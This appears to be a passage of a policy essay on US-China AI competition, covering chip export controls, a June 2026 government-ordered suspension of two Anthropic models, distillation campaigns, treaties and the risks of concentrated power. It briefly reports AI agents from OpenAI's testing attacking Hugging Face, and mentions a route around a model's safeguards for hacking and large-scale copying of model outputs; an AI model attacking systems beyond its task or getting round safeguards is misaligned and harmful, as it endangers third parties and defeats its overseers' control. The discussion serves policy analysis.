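By November 2026, sellers needed a US licence to send the most advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to companies based in China wherever they operated, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). In 2025 the US government let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a limited version of its best chips, in return for 15% of the revenue from those sales.

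Chinese companies could also rent chips in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. Sellers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. The limit is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

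That still allows substantial training runs. At full speed, 750 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in about 16 days. A company could try to rent smaller amounts from several data centres, but the rule treats data centres that share work as one.

Sellers also need a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion. American companies there are exempt if they report regularly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule covers the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved organisations. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Officials will consider applications case by case, so the rule's effect will depend on how many they approve.

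It is hard to tell how much the controls have slowed China. The 16-fold gap in computing power is consistent with the controls working, but American companies would probably have more chips anyway, because they have much more money. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, said in 2025 that the controls had not slowed China's progress (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*). Nvidia had a commercial interest in that view. His claim has some support, since Chinese models are only about seven months behind even though their makers have far fewer chips. But if IFP is right about distillation, the controls may have slowed China considerably while copying made up for much of the loss.

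China is also trying to replace American chips. Jones reports that its government has pressed companies to buy from local suppliers. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy called "fast follow", which includes trying to match American chip production, where China is still far behind. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* cites an analysis that put the total computing capacity of Huawei, the Chinese chip designer, at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese self-reliance is therefore a small threat to the American lead for now. If China later succeeded in replacing American chips, the United States would lose its main means of slowing China.

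Export controls could also increase the danger if they left China close behind and more hostile, because a country in that position may gamble on unsafe technology. Beijing threatened countermeasures the day after Washington announced the November rule, The Straits Times reported.

The controls also depend on other countries, because Dutch and Taiwanese companies dominate important parts of chip production. Paul Triolo argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that Washington dragged Japan and the Netherlands into its contest with China, and that both still resist some of the rules. An American government that alienated its allies could find its lead harder to defend, so supporters of a national lead have good reason to oppose political insularity.

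### Keeping dangerous models at home

Governments can also restrict who uses an AI model, which could keep it away from foreign criminals and armies and make it harder for rivals to copy. In June 2026, the United States temporarily tried to stop all foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was available only to selected users. On 12 June, the government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, including Americans, and kept its other models running. The order was the first known use of export controls against a particular advanced AI model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable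 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

Anthropic said officials were worried about a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it for hacking. It called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written explanation. It also argued that the same standard could stop every new model in the industry, according to AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). The available accounts come largely from the company, so it is hard to judge whether the order was justified.

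Even if the danger was real, nationality was a poor way to decide who should have access, because an American criminal could misuse the model and a foreign security expert might use it to repair software. Anthropic was more precise in April, when it gave an earlier model, Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations through a cybersecurity project, as Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports.

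A ban on foreign users could also weaken the country that imposes it. More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degrees in China, according to 80,000 Hours, and many people who build American AI are foreign nationals. Other countries may respond by building their own systems. AM.ee reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, reacted to the suspension by stressing technological sovereignty and pointing to a £1.1 billion British investment in AI chips. If many allies reacted the same way, a policy meant to stop the spread of advanced AI could lead more countries to develop it.

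Restrictions could still give defenders useful time. 80,000 Hours expects Chinese companies to match a new American capability about six months later, and these companies often release their models for anyone to download. A six-month delay would protect banks and hospitals if they needed four months to fix the weaknesses a new model could find, but it would help much less if they needed a year.

More selective measures may also slow copying. ChinaTalk describes a campaign in which Alibaba collected 151 million exchanges with American models. Anthropic now hides its models' full reasoning and tries to detect such campaigns. It says early evidence suggests these measures have cut data collection by 90% to 99%, but it still expects attackers to find ways around them. A grey market in China also resells access to Anthropic's models.

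American policy on these restrictions has been inconsistent. In November, five months after the suspension, the government formally abolished an unenforced Biden-era control on exporting the weights of advanced AI models, according to Holland & Knight. None of these restrictions would prevent a loss of control inside an American lab. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own testing, so the attack did not depend on a foreign user obtaining them.

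### When cooperation does harm

Cooperation on safety can help a rival build more capable AI, because some safety methods also improve capability and foreign inspectors could learn a company's training methods. This risk is smaller if the two sides exchange only incident reports and tests for dangerous abilities. Institute for Progress researchers recommend that the United States and China use their official dialogue to write guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways of checking compliance. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a related article by Fist, Khan and colleagues, also recommends that the United States extend its lead to gain time and strengthen its position in negotiations.

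A treaty could do more damage if only one side kept it. If a leader six months ahead honoured a halt for a year while its rival secretly continued at full speed, the leader would end the year six months behind. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme makes this fear reasonable. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, the security analyst Jeremie Harris argues that the United States doesn't yet have the technology to confirm a Chinese halt. He also considers a treaty unrealistic because the Senate would have to approve it.

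Whether an imperfect treaty is still worth signing depends on the alternative. Suppose the leader could use its own lead to reduce the chance of catastrophe to 14%. A treaty would reduce it to 5% if both sides complied, but raise it to 25% if the rival cheated. If c is the chance of cheating, the treaty is safer when

0.05(1 − c) + 0.25c < 0.14, which means c < 0.45

The treaty could therefore be the safer choice even with a 40% chance that the rival would cheat. A government that also feared defeat would need more confidence that the rival would comply, and one that doubted it would use its own lead carefully would need less. These probabilities are illustrative, but they show why an argument against a treaty must also consider the dangers of having none.

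International negotiations can also produce weak rules, because governments that disagree may settle for whatever the most reluctant among them will accept. Weak rules do little harm if countries can exceed them, but they do more if they prevent stricter national laws or if governments treat a vague declaration as proof that they have dealt with the problem. The same issue arises within countries. TheZvi notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei presents his proposals for American legislation as a minimum and opposes broad limits on what states may add.

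### World tyranny and power at home

Some people fear that an international authority strong enough to control AI would become a permanent tyranny. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks included a repressive world regime, because humanity could lose its future without dying out. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that a totalitarian world government would be especially hard to remove. Foreign armies have defeated some past dictatorships, and the example of freer countries has weakened others, but a world government would have no foreign rivals. AI could make such a regime more secure by replacing the soldiers and officials who might refuse its orders.

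The danger from an international authority depends on what it controls. The IAEA has no army and no bombs, so it could hardly impose a dictatorship, and neither could an agency that counted chips. An agency that built the world's only superintelligence would be far more dangerous, since whoever took control of it might dominate everyone. The joint project in the 2023 draft treaty is therefore a greater political risk than the MIRI draft's ban, although the ban would require intrusive monitoring and give two governments great influence over the rest.

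A national project could create the same danger with fewer people able to object. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a state that gained a decisive advantage through superintelligence could replace today's system of independent states with a hierarchy. Its government would in effect become a world authority, and most people under it would have no vote. Its own citizens might also lose power if officials no longer needed their labour, taxes or military service.

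American institutions could limit this danger, but it is uncertain how much control they have over AI. In September 2026, The New York Times reported that Trump thought a smart president was all that was needed to rein in AI. The June suspension showed that officials can stop a major company within hours. This power could help in an emergency, but a government could also use it to favour companies that obey it.

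Leaving the decision to companies would concentrate power in a different way. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is ahead and preparing to go public. An agreement among the leading companies to slow down could also protect them from new competitors. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support.

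Dividing the technology among several countries would make it harder for one government to rule the rest, but it would also leave more projects that could race each other or lose control of their AI. A joint project in which several governments each held a veto might reduce both dangers, provided no member could seize the system. That would require more cooperation than governments have shown, and each would have to trust safeguards that nobody has tested.

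### When a lead lowers the risk

A national lead can lower the risk if it is large, secure and used for safety work. The lead must last long enough to finish that work. If researchers needed a year to learn how to control the next generation of AI, a seven-month lead would run out first. Nobody knows how long the work will take, and a lead of several months may not be enough if AI starts to improve itself rapidly.

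The lead must also be secure against theft and copying. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead, but China can steal or copy two months' worth of work, and American leaders insist on keeping a three-month margin. That leaves the United States only four months to spend on safety.

Domestic competition could reduce this time further. If the best American company is two months ahead of another American company, it can slow down by only two months before losing first place, however far behind China is. The companies could use more of the national lead if they all slowed down together, which is why Amodei's plan includes limits on speed in democracies. TheZvi doubts his broader strategy of leading the industry in order to improve it, because a company that races to superintelligence encourages others to race too.

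The people who value the American lead most are often the least willing to give up any of it by slowing down. David Sacks, when he was Trump's adviser on AI, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts". Two days after Amodei published his September essay, Trump called efforts to slow AI development a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.
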